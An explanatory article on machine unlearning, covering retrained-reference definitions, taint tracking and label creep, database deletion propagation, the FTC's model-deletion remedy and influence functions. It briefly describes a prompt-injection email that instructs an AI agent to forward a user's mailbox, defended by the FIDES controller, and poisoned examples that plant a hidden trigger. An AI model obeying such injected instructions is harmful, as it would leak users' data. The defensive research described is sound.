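# Removing one source's influence from a trained model, and the damage to what other sources taught it

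## What it means to take one source out of a blend

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a model that has already learned from it. The need can arise for anything computed from many sources, such as a statistical average, a summary table computed from a database, a spam filter or a language model. A source may be a person, a publisher, a dataset or a collection of documents. Consent to use its data may later be withdrawn, or the data may turn out to be bad. Deleting the source's files is easy, but their effect remains in the blended result, in the same numbers that hold the other sources' contributions.

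The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, argued that a system should be able to drop a piece of data along with everything it had computed from it. In one of their examples, a member of their laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and the owner's phone kept showing news about the show even after he deleted the search record. The matter became more pressing in 2018, when the European Union's data protection regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, began to apply. Machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover models trained on the data as well, but in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) describe this reading as still up for debate.

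### Blends that allow subtraction

In some blends, one source can be removed exactly and with little computation. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that if the artifact is a sum, deleting one contribution takes a single subtraction. An average works too, if somebody kept the total and the count. For example, ten readings with an average of 6 have a total of 60. If the source of a reading of 15 withdraws, we can subtract 15 and divide the remaining 45 by nine to get the new average of 5, without looking at the other nine readings.

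Cao and Yang showed that a good deal of machine learning has this additive form, in which the model depends on the data only through a few sums and each example adds its own separate term. A naive Bayes spam filter, for instance, uses the number of spam messages and the number of those that contain a given word. To remove one message, the operator lowers the relevant counts by one and recomputes the probabilities, which gives the same filter as training without that message. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, subtraction took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

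The median is a simple blend that lacks this form. The median of 2, 5, 6, 9 and 40 is 6. Without the 40, the median is 5 (taking the lower of the two middle values), which can't be worked out from the 6 and the 40 alone. The new median depends on how the removed value compared with all the others. The same problem is worse in neural networks.

### Why a trained model is different

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. Training is the search for good weights. It starts from arbitrary values. The training program takes an example, runs the model on it and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the right answer. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight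 went up a little, and it moves each weight a small step the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t, x_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights before step $t$, $x_t$ the data used in that step, $\ell$ the loss, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning runs the same procedure, starting from the weights of an already trained model and usually using a smaller and more specialised dataset.

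The gradient depends on $w_t$ as well as on $x_t$, and $w_t$ depends on all the data that came before. Subtracting one source's updates can therefore give the wrong result, even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0, source A's data pull it towards 4, source B's pull it towards 8, and each step covers half the remaining distance. If A comes first, A's step takes the weight from 0 to 2, and B's step takes it from 2 to 5. If A then withdraws, subtracting its logged change of 2 gives 3, but training on B alone would have given 4. The results differ because A had already moved the weight part of the way towards 8, which made B's step shorter. If B comes first, the weight ends at 4 instead of 5, and A's step has length zero, although A's data have not changed.

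With longer training and shrinking steps, both orders in this toy case would settle at 6, the plain average, and subtraction would work again. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) explains that order stops mattering to the final solution when the loss is convex (a single bowl with one lowest point), but that a neural network's loss is not convex, so the order of the data can decide which of many solutions the training reaches.

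In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) showed that, in general, the final weights are approximately the starting weights plus two sums. The first adds up gradients taken at the starting weights, and a source's share of it can be removed by simple arithmetic. The second contains products of data from one step with data from earlier steps. In the toy case, the first sum is 6 in either order, while the second is −1 when A goes first and −2 when B does, and it comes from A and B jointly. Thudi and colleagues found that the main part of the second sum has about as many terms involving a given example as there were training steps. Each term takes at least as much computation as a gradient, so with one example per step, finding them all takes about as much computation as training again. They also describe an earlier proposal to log every update and add back the ones that involved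 the data being removed. This reverses the source's own steps but leaves its effect on the steps taken with other sources' data.

Later training also changes the effect of an earlier step. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) derives an estimate in which each later step multiplies an early change by a factor that depends on that step's data. In the toy case, the one later step halves A's move of 2, so that move accounts for only 1 of the final 5.

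Cao and Yang wrote that in gradient descent, removing one sample may alter every iteration after it. They proposed resuming training from the already trained model's parameters, using only the remaining data. For a detector of malicious PDF files, this took 2.4 iterations on average, compared with 42 from scratch. The result is exactly the same as retraining from scratch if training can converge to only one solution, but a large neural network has more than one.

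### The model that never saw the source

Nobody can identify which part of a model's weights came from a given source, so researchers define removal by comparison with another model. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, whose influence should stay. The retrained reference is the model that the same training procedure produces from the retain set alone. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, observe that retraining from scratch assures the data's owner that its influence is gone, because data that was never used in training cannot have shaped the weights. However, retraining a large model takes a great deal of computation. Unlearning changes the existing model to approximate the retrained reference with less computation.

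Training involves chance, so the reference is strictly a probability distribution over possible models. A common formal definition considers the probability that unlearning produces a model in a given set and the probability that retraining does. For every set, each probability must be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the other, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Unlearning is exact when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero.

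By this standard, a perfectly unlearned model may still answer correctly about the forgotten examples, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. If the forget set is a few ordinary photographs of cats, the reference model retrained without them will still recognise them from all the other cats it has seen, so unlearning should barely change the model. If the forget set is one photograph of a cat that somebody labelled "chair", only a model trained on that label would repeat it, so unlearning should remove that answer. If the forgotten examples also supported the model's answers on other data, those answers should get worse too.

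An unlearned model should lose what it could have learned only from the removed source. Suppose a local newspaper withdraws its archive, and no other source covered the town council. The retrained reference has no information about the council, and neither should the unlearned model, even if its users object. But if the unlearned model also gets worse on a neighbouring town that a different newspaper covered, and the retrained reference does not, the difference is collateral damage, meaning harm to retained knowledge or behaviour that retraining without the forget set would not have caused.

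### Three requests with different right answers

People who ask for a model to "forget" something may want to remove the influence of particular data, remove a piece of knowledge regardless of who supplied it, or stop a behaviour. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that helps distinguish these aims. A newspaper reports a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Tokyo, and Wikipedia describes the same event in other words. Suppose several other newspapers also printed the magnitude, but only this article included an interview with a shopkeeper.

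| Request | The article's wording | The magnitude | The shopkeeper's account | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the article's influence | Gone | Stays | Gone | A model retrained without the article |
| Remove knowledge of the earthquake | Gone | Gone | Gone | A model retrained without any document about the earthquake |
| Stop the model from reproducing the article | Never in the output | May appear | May appear in other words | A rule about outputs |

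If the model can no longer give the magnitude, the removal has failed the first request and partly met the second. Which request applies depends on who is asking and why. US copyright protects a work's expression but not its facts, as Bogen and colleagues explain, so a publisher with a copyright complaint has little claim to the magnitude.

Jeung and colleagues built a test of this distinction. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents in different styles. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also includes twelve who appear in no other. A model that unlearns one document should lose that document's wording and its twelve exclusive professors but keep the shared sixty. Most of the nine unlearning methods they tested could remove the wording, but often failed to erase the exclusive knowledge without damaging the shared knowledge.

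Removing data and blocking outputs are different requests, and fulfilling one does not fulfil the other. CommonCanvas, an image generator whose makers left unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse out of its training data, can still generate Mickey Mouse because the character appears in people's personal photographs. Bogen and colleagues use this example to show that removing data does not guarantee anything about outputs. Blocking outputs also does not remove the underlying information. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise Spider-Man, so the complete system still holds information about the character.

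Someone who asks for knowledge to be removed usually has only some examples of the unwanted material, so a method has to generalise from those to the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods worked when the forget set held every corrupted example but failed badly when it held only some. They also concede that certain abilities, such as detecting edges in images, may draw on so many kinds of example that there is no natural set of data to leave out, in which case "a model retrained without it" has no clear meaning.

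### What the word should cover

In their International Conference on Machine Learning position paper, *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only the first request. (Yoon and No also worked on DUSK.) They reason that a precisely specified forget set gives researchers a right answer to check against, at least in principle, while the other requests depend on somebody's policy. "Forget how to make bombs" might cover only step-by-step instructions, or a good part of chemistry as well. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, the training data cannot settle whether it may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

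The loose usage also harms research, they argue, because a method can be credited with unlearning it has not achieved. Many tests count unlearning as a success when the model stops giving the reference answer. A model that refuses every question about the forget set therefore scores better than the retrained reference, which would still get some answers partly right from other data. Refusal can also hide what the source taught. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. Blocking the original problems leaves that improvement in place. If the retrained reference lacks the skill, a properly unlearned model must lose it too, and Yoon and colleagues accept this even when everybody would like to keep the skill.

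Triantafillou and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but reverse the terms. They call the first request "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Despite the different labels, both camps want researchers to name the model they are trying to match.

Yoon and colleagues take up several objections, the most practical of which is that a retrained model may not be what stakeholders want. It may produce plausible falsehoods where the deleted data used to supply the truth. It may also still answer the "forgotten" question from other sources, as with the earthquake, which looks like failure to the person who asked for deletion. They grant both points but reply that neither affects their definition, under which unlearning removes one dataset's influence and doesn't guarantee accuracy or silence. Someone who wants the model to withhold a fact that authorised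 sources also supply is asking for a policy on outputs, and should describe it and test it as one. This reply successfully defends the definition, but it leaves stakeholders to decide whether deletion was the right thing to ask for, which was probably the most important decision.

Cohen and colleagues show that matching the retrained reference can also expose the data of people who never requested deletion. In the median example above, the published median is initially 6. When the owner of the 40 withdraws, exact recomputation gives 5, which is another person's value. For a task they construct, they prove that an algorithm can release a single answer with strong privacy protection, yet an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by deleting those records one at a time and watching the recomputed answers. Exact agreement with retraining causes this leak,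 so distinguishing deletion from policy does not solve the problem. However, the attacker must see the output after each deletion, and Cohen and colleagues add that some existing unlearning methods also satisfy their stricter definition, which protects the remaining data.

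## Tracing everything a source could have touched

Before removing a source, an operator has to find out where its data went. The most cautious method is taint tracking, a technique from computer security. The operator attaches a taint label to each piece of data that enters a system, and the system copies the label to everything it computes from that data. If the tracking is complete, a result without the source's label can't depend on the source, though a result with the label might depend on it heavily or not at all.

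### How labels spread

Security engineers use these labels to stop secrets from leaving a program, or to keep untrusted input away from sensitive operations. Ching, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Filament*, set out the standard rules, which come from the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. The labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. With two contributors, A and B, there are four possible labels: none, A, B and AB. The join of A and B is AB, and so is the join of A and AB. For tracking contributors, a label is therefore just a set of names, and the join is the union of the sets:

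$$L(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)) = L(x_1)\cup\dots\cup L(x_n)$$

The label $L$ of a value names every source that could have touched it. For any computation $f$ on the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the output's label is $L(f(x_1,\dots,x_n)) = L(x_1) \cup \dots \cup L(x_n)$, so ordinary computation can add names to a label but never remove them. If a program multiplies a number from A by a number from B, the product is labeled AB, even if A's number was 1 and changed nothing.

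A program creates an explicit flow of information when it copies a value or calculates with it, and an implicit flow when the value affects which code it runs. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that holds a secret password and a variable that starts as "false". If the password is "topSecret", the program sets the variable to "true". It then sends the variable over the network. The program never copies any of the password into the variable, but anyone who receives "true" and knows the code learns the password. Someone who receives "false" can rule out "topSecret", even though the program skipped the assignment and so wrote nothing that a tracker could have labelled.

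To catch the flow in the "true" case, a tracker also labels the program's current position. When the program enters a branch whose condition depends on A's data, the position takes A's label, and so does everything the program writes inside the branch. When the program leaves the branch, the position gets its old label back. Ching and colleagues explain that older systems labelled a whole running process instead, so a process that had once read a secret could no longer produce a public output. Many trackers ignore implicit flows, and security researchers often use the name "taint tracking" only for these simpler tools.

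A system that never removed labels would soon be useless, because labels only accumulate. A login page has to show whether the password was right, but that answer depends on the password and so carries its label. Somebody must decide that the answer reveals too little to matter and remove the label, which is called declassification. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a version of this into FIDES, a controller for AI agents (language models that can operate software tools). Suppose a stranger's e-mail contains hidden instructions to forward the user's mailbox. FIDES can keep the e-mail out of the main model's view and let a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about it in a fixed format. A plain yes or no can't contain an instruction, so a policy can allow that answer where it would forbid the e-mail itself. With suitable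 policies, FIDES stopped every attack of this kind in the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used.

For someone removing a contributor, declassifying a derived result would mean deciding that it no longer counts as the contributor's data. This might be easy to decide for the number of articles a newspaper published each year. It is harder for a model that learned its prose style partly from those articles, and the labels can't be used to determine the answer.

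### One training step is enough

Each new weight depends on the old weights and on the data in that step, so the join rule gives, for every weight that the step changes,

$$L(w_{t+1}) = L(w_t)\cup L(x_t)$$

where $L(w_t)$ collects the labels of all the old weights that went into the calculation. If the data $x_t$ include one article from a newspaper, every weight that the step changed now carries the newspaper's label. The next step spreads the label further, because it computes its gradients using weights that already carry it. After a full training run on a million labelled documents, practically every weight has the same label, a list of all million.

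In the earlier example of a model with a single weight, A's step had length zero when B went first. A strict tracker still adds A's name to the weight's label, since the program used A's data to compute the new value. The weight does depend on that data, because it would have ended at 5 instead of 4 if A's data had pulled towards 6 instead of 4. But the label records only which sources could have affected the weight, not how much they did, so it is the same whether A moved the weight by 2, by a billionth or not at all.

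Labels are more useful for whole files than for individual weights. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) made before training reached the newspaper's first article has no newspaper label and needs no unlearning. This is one reason some designs that confine a source save checkpoints during training. The label also passes to every model fine-tuned from a labelled one, and to any model trained on a labelled model's outputs. An operator with good records can list all of these models, but might miss one without them.

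Such records are known as data provenance. According to *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026), database provenance systems trace individual rows through queries but not through the numerical operations of a neural network. Tools for machine-learning pipelines record which datasets and processing steps produced a model, but don't measure how much each example mattered. Traceprop tries to connect the two by storing a compressed copy of each example's gradient during training, together with the name of the file it came from. The paper tested this with LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For a 1-billion-parameter model, Traceprop added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time, compared with 10.7% for the best existing tool. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%.

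These records let an operator find the examples that came from a withdrawn file and assemble them into the forget set. The records do not by themselves give the file's effect on the finished model, because a stored gradient describes one step, and later steps may shrink or redirect its effect. Nautival also tested whether scores computed from the gradients could find mislabelled examples and examples planted to give the model a hidden trigger. The scores did no better than simpler signals, such as the size of the gradient.

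### How far labels creep

Label creep is the spread of taint labels to so many values that the labels no longer distinguish between them. To measure it, Staicu and colleagues ran 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems, including ones that let an attacker run code on a server and ones that secretly identified a visitor's browser. They defined the label creep ratio as the number of times a program stored a labelled value divided by the number of times it stored any value.

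Under the strictest tracking, the ratio rose steadily during most runs and peaked at 20% on average. Implicit flows accounted for much of it. Tracking only explicit flows gave a ratio 45.4% smaller than also tracking the implicit flows visible in a run, like the "true" case of the password program. Adding implicit flows that aren't visible in a run, like the "false" case, barely changed the ratio.

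One of the programs shows why implicit flows add so many labels. It checks whether a user's query is a function, and if so, it stores two constants. Because the program stores them inside a branch that depends on the query, both constants get the query's label, even though the user could influence only whether they were stored, not their values. The extra labels seldom helped find security problems. Explicit flows were enough to detect every problem in the server programs. Some of the browser programs also needed the visible implicit flows, but none of the 56 programs needed the invisible ones.

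The 20% figure is probably low for programs in general, because Staicu and colleagues labelled only the inputs relevant to one known problem in each program. The figure for model training should be much higher still. An ordinary program does plenty of work that never touches the labelled input, such as setting up its menus or reading its configuration. A training step runs its data through the whole model and then adjusts the weights accordingly, so hardly any of its work is unrelated to that data.

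Networks of AI agents lie somewhere between the two. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated labels spreading as agents passed results to each other. A better arrangement of the agents reduced label creep but could not prevent it, so declassification is still needed.

### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Language models also blend sources when they answer a question. An assistant may read ten documents, some trusted and some not, and write one paragraph from them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through such a model an open problem, and says the safe assumption is that the answer carries the labels of all ten. It suggests improving on this by attaching an amount to each label, or by removing or altering an input and measuring what changes.

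Removing an input is much easier here than in training. The documents sit in the prompt and have left no trace in the weights, so anyone can run the model again without one of them. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use this to keep only the labels of documents that influenced the answer. Their procedure, permissive propagation, first runs the model on the full set of documents $C$ and gets an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. It then tries less restrictive labels. For each candidate label $L'$, it keeps only the documents $C_{L'}$ that the label allows, and it measures how well the model can still predict $y$. The candidate passes if

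$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C_{L'}) \le \lambda$$

where $U$ is the negative of perplexity (a measure of how surprising the model finds a text) and $\lambda$ is the loss that the operator will tolerate. Finally, the system picks a label that passed, runs the model again on the smaller set of documents, and returns the new answer with the new label.

Suppose a user asks for the population of New York City, and a web search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. The plain join rule would mark the answer as untrusted. Permissive propagation determines that the trusted page is enough to predict the answer, regenerates the answer from that page alone, and marks it as trusted.

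The second run makes the procedure much safer than its influence estimates alone would. If the search wrongly discards a document that mattered, the new answer may be worse, but it can't contain anything from that document, because the model generates it without that document. Like the retrained reference, the second run excludes the discarded material, but it requires only one more answer instead of another training run. A small implicit flow remains, since the discarded documents helped determine which label passed the test.

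Siddiqui and colleagues first tested the search on questions about invented people whose details were spread over 14 documents, each with its own label. It identified exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of the questions, out of about 16,000 possible sets each time. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 2% of the questions with a small Llama 2 model and 13% with a large one. On news articles, which were harder, the small model gave the answer a better label in 57% of the cases where that was possible, but in 23% of the cases where it lowered a label, it had dropped one that the answer needed.

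More than one set of documents can be enough to produce the same answer. In one of the paper's examples, a question can be answered from documents A, B and C together, or from A and D, because D repeats what B and C contain. Dropping either B or D alone doesn't change the answer, but dropping both does. When every document has its own label, the search is also slow because there are so many combinations to check. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, one comparison is enough.

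*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated runs. Most language models are transformers, in which information moves between positions in the text only through attention, which lets each position draw on earlier ones. Xu and colleagues proved that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only if a chain of attention links it to the output. But a model may attend strongly to a piece of text without using it, and an input that receives only faint attention may still determine the answer. So they trained a classifier on calls where the right answer was known, and set its threshold to miss about 1% of the inputs that did reach the output.

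They tested it on real calls to language models from 2,103 groups of open-source projects. Only 12–14% of the inputs had failed to reach the output, so the plain join rule was right about the rest. Sightline removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In an agent, one call's output becomes the next call's input, so unnecessary labels build up. Sightline removed about half of this label creep. The 1% figure is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

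*GIF* (2026) instead assigns each input an amount of influence. It measures how far the probabilities of the model's possible outputs would shift if the input's internal representation changed slightly. An amount is more informative than a label, but a small one can mislead. Xu and colleagues show that sensitivity measures of this type contain a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word it chose. At a probability of 99.9%, the factor is 0.001, so the measured influence nearly vanishes even if the input completely determined the choice. Such high probabilities are common. In one in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B, the alternatives together had less than 1% of the probability. Measuring influence by removing one input at a time works poorly when another input repeats the same material. In that case, the method scored between 54 and 69 at detecting influence,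 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Both problems also affect estimates of how much a source mattered in training.

### Removing one row from a database view

Labels in a database can be exact, so we can see what removal damages even when the tracing is certain. Suppose Ann and Ben belong to group g, and g may read the files f1 and f2. The database stores these facts as four rows, two in a table of memberships and two in a table of rights. A view, the result of a stored query, joins the two tables and lists who may read what: (Ann, f1), (Ann, f2), (Ben, f1) and (Ben, f2). The row (Ann, f1) depends on exactly two facts, Ann's membership and g's right to f1.

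If someone withdraws a stored fact, the database runs the query again. The reverse task, called deletion propagation, is to choose which stored facts to delete so that an unwanted row disappears from the view. For example, if Ann should no longer be able to read f1, the unwanted row is the one that gives her access to it.

| Stored fact deleted | Also lost from the view | Left in the view |
|---|---|---|
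| Ann's membership of g | (Ann, f2) | (Ben, f1), (Ben, f2) |
| g's right to f1 | (Ben, f1) | (Ann, f2), (Ben, f2) |

Every deletion that removes (Ann, f1) also removes something else. Kimelfeld, Vondrák and Williams, in *Maximizing conjunctive views in deletion propagation*, note that such extra losses are often unavoidable. The view side-effect problem is to keep them as small as possible. As Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015), in *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, define it, we have a query $Q$, a database $D$ and an unwanted row $t$, and look for a set of stored facts $\Gamma$ whose deletion removes $t$ from the view. The side effects are the other rows that disappear:

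$$\Delta = Q(D) \setminus \big(Q(D\setminus\Gamma)\cup\{t\}\big)$$

The aim is to make $\Delta$ as small as possible. In Ann's case, the minimum is one row.

A related problem is to delete as few stored rows as possible, whatever happens to the view. Deleting fewer stored rows can do more damage to the view. In an example from Freire and colleagues, deleting one stored row removes the unwanted row and one other from the view, while deleting two different stored rows removes only the unwanted one.

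With one group, there are only two deletions to compare. Now suppose Ann belongs to 30 groups, each of which may read f1. For every group, the administrator must delete either Ann's membership or the group's right to read f1, which gives $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. The groups can't be handled one by one, because Ann loses f2 only if no remaining group gives her access to it. *Causes for Query Answers from Databases, Datalog Abduction and View-Updates* (Salimi and Bertossi, 2016) cites an earlier proof that even deciding whether any deletion without side effects exists is NP-complete for conjunctive queries, the common type that combines tables by matching their entries. NP-complete means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case.

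Whether a particular view is hard depends on what the query throws away. Ann's view drops the group column, so one row can stand for many different routes from a person to a file. If the view listed person, group and file, each row would have exactly one route, and the administrator would only need to compare two deletions. Freire and colleagues list several classes of query that a computer can handle in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the database:

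- queries that select and join rows without dropping any columns
- "key-preserving" queries, which keep the columns that identify each stored row
- "head-dominated" queries, which may drop columns as long as, in each group of tables linked through dropped columns, a single table contains all the columns that the view keeps from that group

For queries that use each table at most once, head domination exactly separates the tractable queries from those that fail the test, which are all NP-complete. The person-file view fails because the dropped group column links the two tables, and neither table holds both the person and the file. A view that listed only the people who can read at least one file would pass, because the membership table holds the person. Deleting all of Ann's memberships would remove her from that list without affecting anyone else.

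For a problem in an easy class, a computer can quickly find the least harmful deletion, but even that deletion may do some damage. With the group column kept, for example, removing Ann's access to f1 still removes another row. Some cases in a hard class can also be solved quickly in practice. *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?* (2024) expresses the known variants of the problem in one common form, a set of yes-or-no choices under linear constraints, which general-purpose solvers can work on.

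Databases also allow a finer measure than a label. Suppose Ann also belongs to a second group, h, which may read f1 too. Deleting her membership of g now leaves (Ann, f1) in place, so a test that drops one fact at a time would find no effect. Salimi and Bertossi use a measure called causal responsibility, which is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that must be deleted before deleting this one changes the result. Once Ann's membership of h is deleted, deleting her membership of g removes (Ann, f1), so $k$ is 1 and the responsibility of her membership of g is 1/2. If she belonged only to g, it would be 1.

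These side effects are not always collateral damage in the sense used for trained models. If Ann leaves the group of her own accord, running the query on the remaining data also omits (Ann, f2), so the loss is part of the correct result. It is a harm only if the request was to stop one output, Ann's access to f1, and data was deleted to do it. In that case, the administrator can go beyond deletion by removing Ann from g and putting her in a new group that may read only f2.

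### When a regulator orders deletion

US law has a remedy that works much like a taint label. When a company has obtained or used data unlawfully, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, can seek an order to destroy both the data and the models trained on it. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. That order covered any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the data. Later FTC orders for model deletion have used similar wording. A commissioner described one of them, against the photo-storage company Everalbum in 2021, as making the company forfeit the fruits of its deception.

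The words "in whole or in part" are the join rule in legal form. Wilf-Townsend calls it a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawful file among a billion subjects a model to the same order as a wholly unlawful dataset would. The order doesn't depend on whether the file contributed to the model's value or to any harm, or on whether the company knew about the file. No one has to weigh the model's value against the seriousness of the violation.

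Supporters have a good reason for wanting more than the data deleted. A model keeps working without its training data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps most of what it gained. Fines may not be enough either. If unlawful data earn a company $10 million and regulators catch one such company in five, having to pay back the gain costs $2 million on average, and breaking the law is still profitable. The threat of losing a whole model could change that. Deleting the model also ends any harm it would go on causing, which a fine does not.

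Wilf-Townsend accepts these advantages but objects to the remedy's lack of proportion. FTC officials have called it "algorithmic disgorgement", after the legal rule that wrongdoers must give up their gains. Disgorgement requires a causal link between the wrong and the gain, and the amount must match the gain, but model deletion as the FTC has worded it requires neither. Wilf-Townsend thinks the orders so far were plausibly reasonable, and expects problems with very large models and private lawsuits. A claimant with a small grievance could threaten a company's most valuable asset and extract a settlement far larger than the harm. As of 2025, no US statute dealt specifically with model deletion and no court had ruled on it, so there was little to prevent such a threat.

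The deterrence argument is only a partial answer. It supports penalties larger than the gain, but a court could impose those by multiplying a fine, and a model's value may have little to do with how bad the violation was. A company that knowingly built a small model from stolen records could lose less than one that overlooked a few bad files in a very large dataset. The argument about continuing harm is stronger, but it applies only where the unlawful data contribute to the harm.

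Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts weigh the company's culpability, the hardship to everyone affected (including the public that uses the model) and the availability of narrower remedies. This would be fairer than the current "in whole or in part" wording but harder to apply. Under that wording, a regulator has to prove only that the data went into training, which a provenance record can show. To judge whether a remedy is proportionate, a court would also need to know how much the data changed the model, and it would have to rely on an estimate that the two sides' experts could dispute.

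## Estimating what one source changed: influence functions

A source's leave-one-out effect is the difference between a measurement on the trained model and the same measurement on the retrained reference. Retraining once for every source would take far too much compute, so researchers try to estimate the effect from the original run, which is called data attribution.

The best-known method uses influence functions. An influence function measures how fast a result starts to change as we reduce the weight of one training example. To estimate the effect of deleting the example, we assume the result keeps changing at that rate until the weight reaches zero. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017 (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026).

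### Counting one example slightly less

Suppose that training finds the weights with the lowest total loss. We give each example $i$ a multiplier $a_i$, so that training minimises $\sum_i a_i\,\ell_i(w)$, where $\ell_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$. In ordinary training every multiplier is 1, and setting $a_j$ to 0 deletes example $j$. At the minimum, $\hat w$, the total loss has no slope in any direction, so the examples' gradients cancel out:

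$$\sum_i a_i\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat w)=0$$

If $a_j$ falls slightly, the gradients no longer cancel at the old weights, and the minimum moves to where they do. Differentiating the equation with respect to $a_j$, with all multipliers at 1, gives

$$\nabla \ell_j(\hat w)+H\,\frac{d\hat w}{da_j}=0,\qquad H=\sum_i\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat w)$$

We can solve this for $d\hat w/da_j$. Deleting the example lowers $a_j$ by 1, so the estimated weights without it are

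$$\hat w_{-j}\approx \hat w+H^{-1}\nabla\ell_j(\hat w)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell_j$ points in the direction in which the loss on example $j$ rises. During training, the example pulled the weights the opposite way, and the pulls of the other examples balanced it. Without it, the weights move along the gradient. How far they move depends on the curvature of the total loss, which is described by its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$. For each pair of weights, $H$ gives how quickly the slope along one changes as the other moves. The weights move only a short way before the pulls balance again if the loss curves sharply, but much further if it is nearly flat. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ accounts for the curvature in every direction at once and converts the pull into a distance. With a single weight, this amounts to dividing the gradient by the second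 derivative.

Usually we care about some result $f$, such as the loss on a test question, more than about the weights themselves. Multiplying the estimated movement by the gradient of $f$ gives the estimated change in the result:

$$f(\hat w_{-j})-f(\hat w)\approx\nabla f(\hat w)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j(\hat w)$$

If $f$ is a loss and the number is positive, the example was helping, because the model would do worse without it.

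### A line through three points

We fit a line through the origin to the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 6), using a model whose only weight is the slope $w$. The loss on a point is $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. The best slope is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$, which is 14/6, or about 2.33. The third point's source then withdraws.

The gradient for that point is $x(wx-y)=2(4.67-6)=-2.67$, and the Hessian is the sum of the squared $x$ values, 6. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian gives −0.44, so the estimated slope without the point is 1.89. But the two remaining points lie exactly on a line with slope 1, so refitting to them gives 1.00. The estimated change has the right sign but is only a third of the true size.

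To see why, we can delete the point gradually. With a multiplier $a$ on the third point, the best slope is

$$\hat w(a)=\frac{2+12a}{2+4a}$$

The slope is 2.33 at $a=1$, 2.00 at $a=\tfrac12$, and 1.00 at $a=0$, so the second half of the deletion changes it three times as much as the first. The influence function uses only the initial rate of change, 0.44, but the rate rises to 4 by the end of the deletion.

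The influence estimate for the third point is too small because that point supplies much of the curvature. Its share of the curvature, $x^2$ divided by the sum of the squares, is its leverage $h$, here 4/6. The influence function divides the gradient by the full curvature of 6, although only 2 remains once the point is removed. Dividing −2.67 by 2 gives the true change, −1.33. In least squares, the true effect of deleting one point equals the influence estimate multiplied by $1/(1-h)$. This factor is 3 for the third point but only 1.2 for one of the (1, 1) points, so the estimated slope of 2.56 after deleting a (1, 1) point is close to the true slope of 2.60.

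A large publisher can have high leverage because it supplies so much of the data, and a small source can have it if it's the only one that covers some subject. A local newspaper that was the only source to report on its town council is a likely example, since little other data would constrain the relevant weights. A plain influence function therefore tends to be least accurate for the sources whose removal matters most, and it tends to underestimate how much would change.

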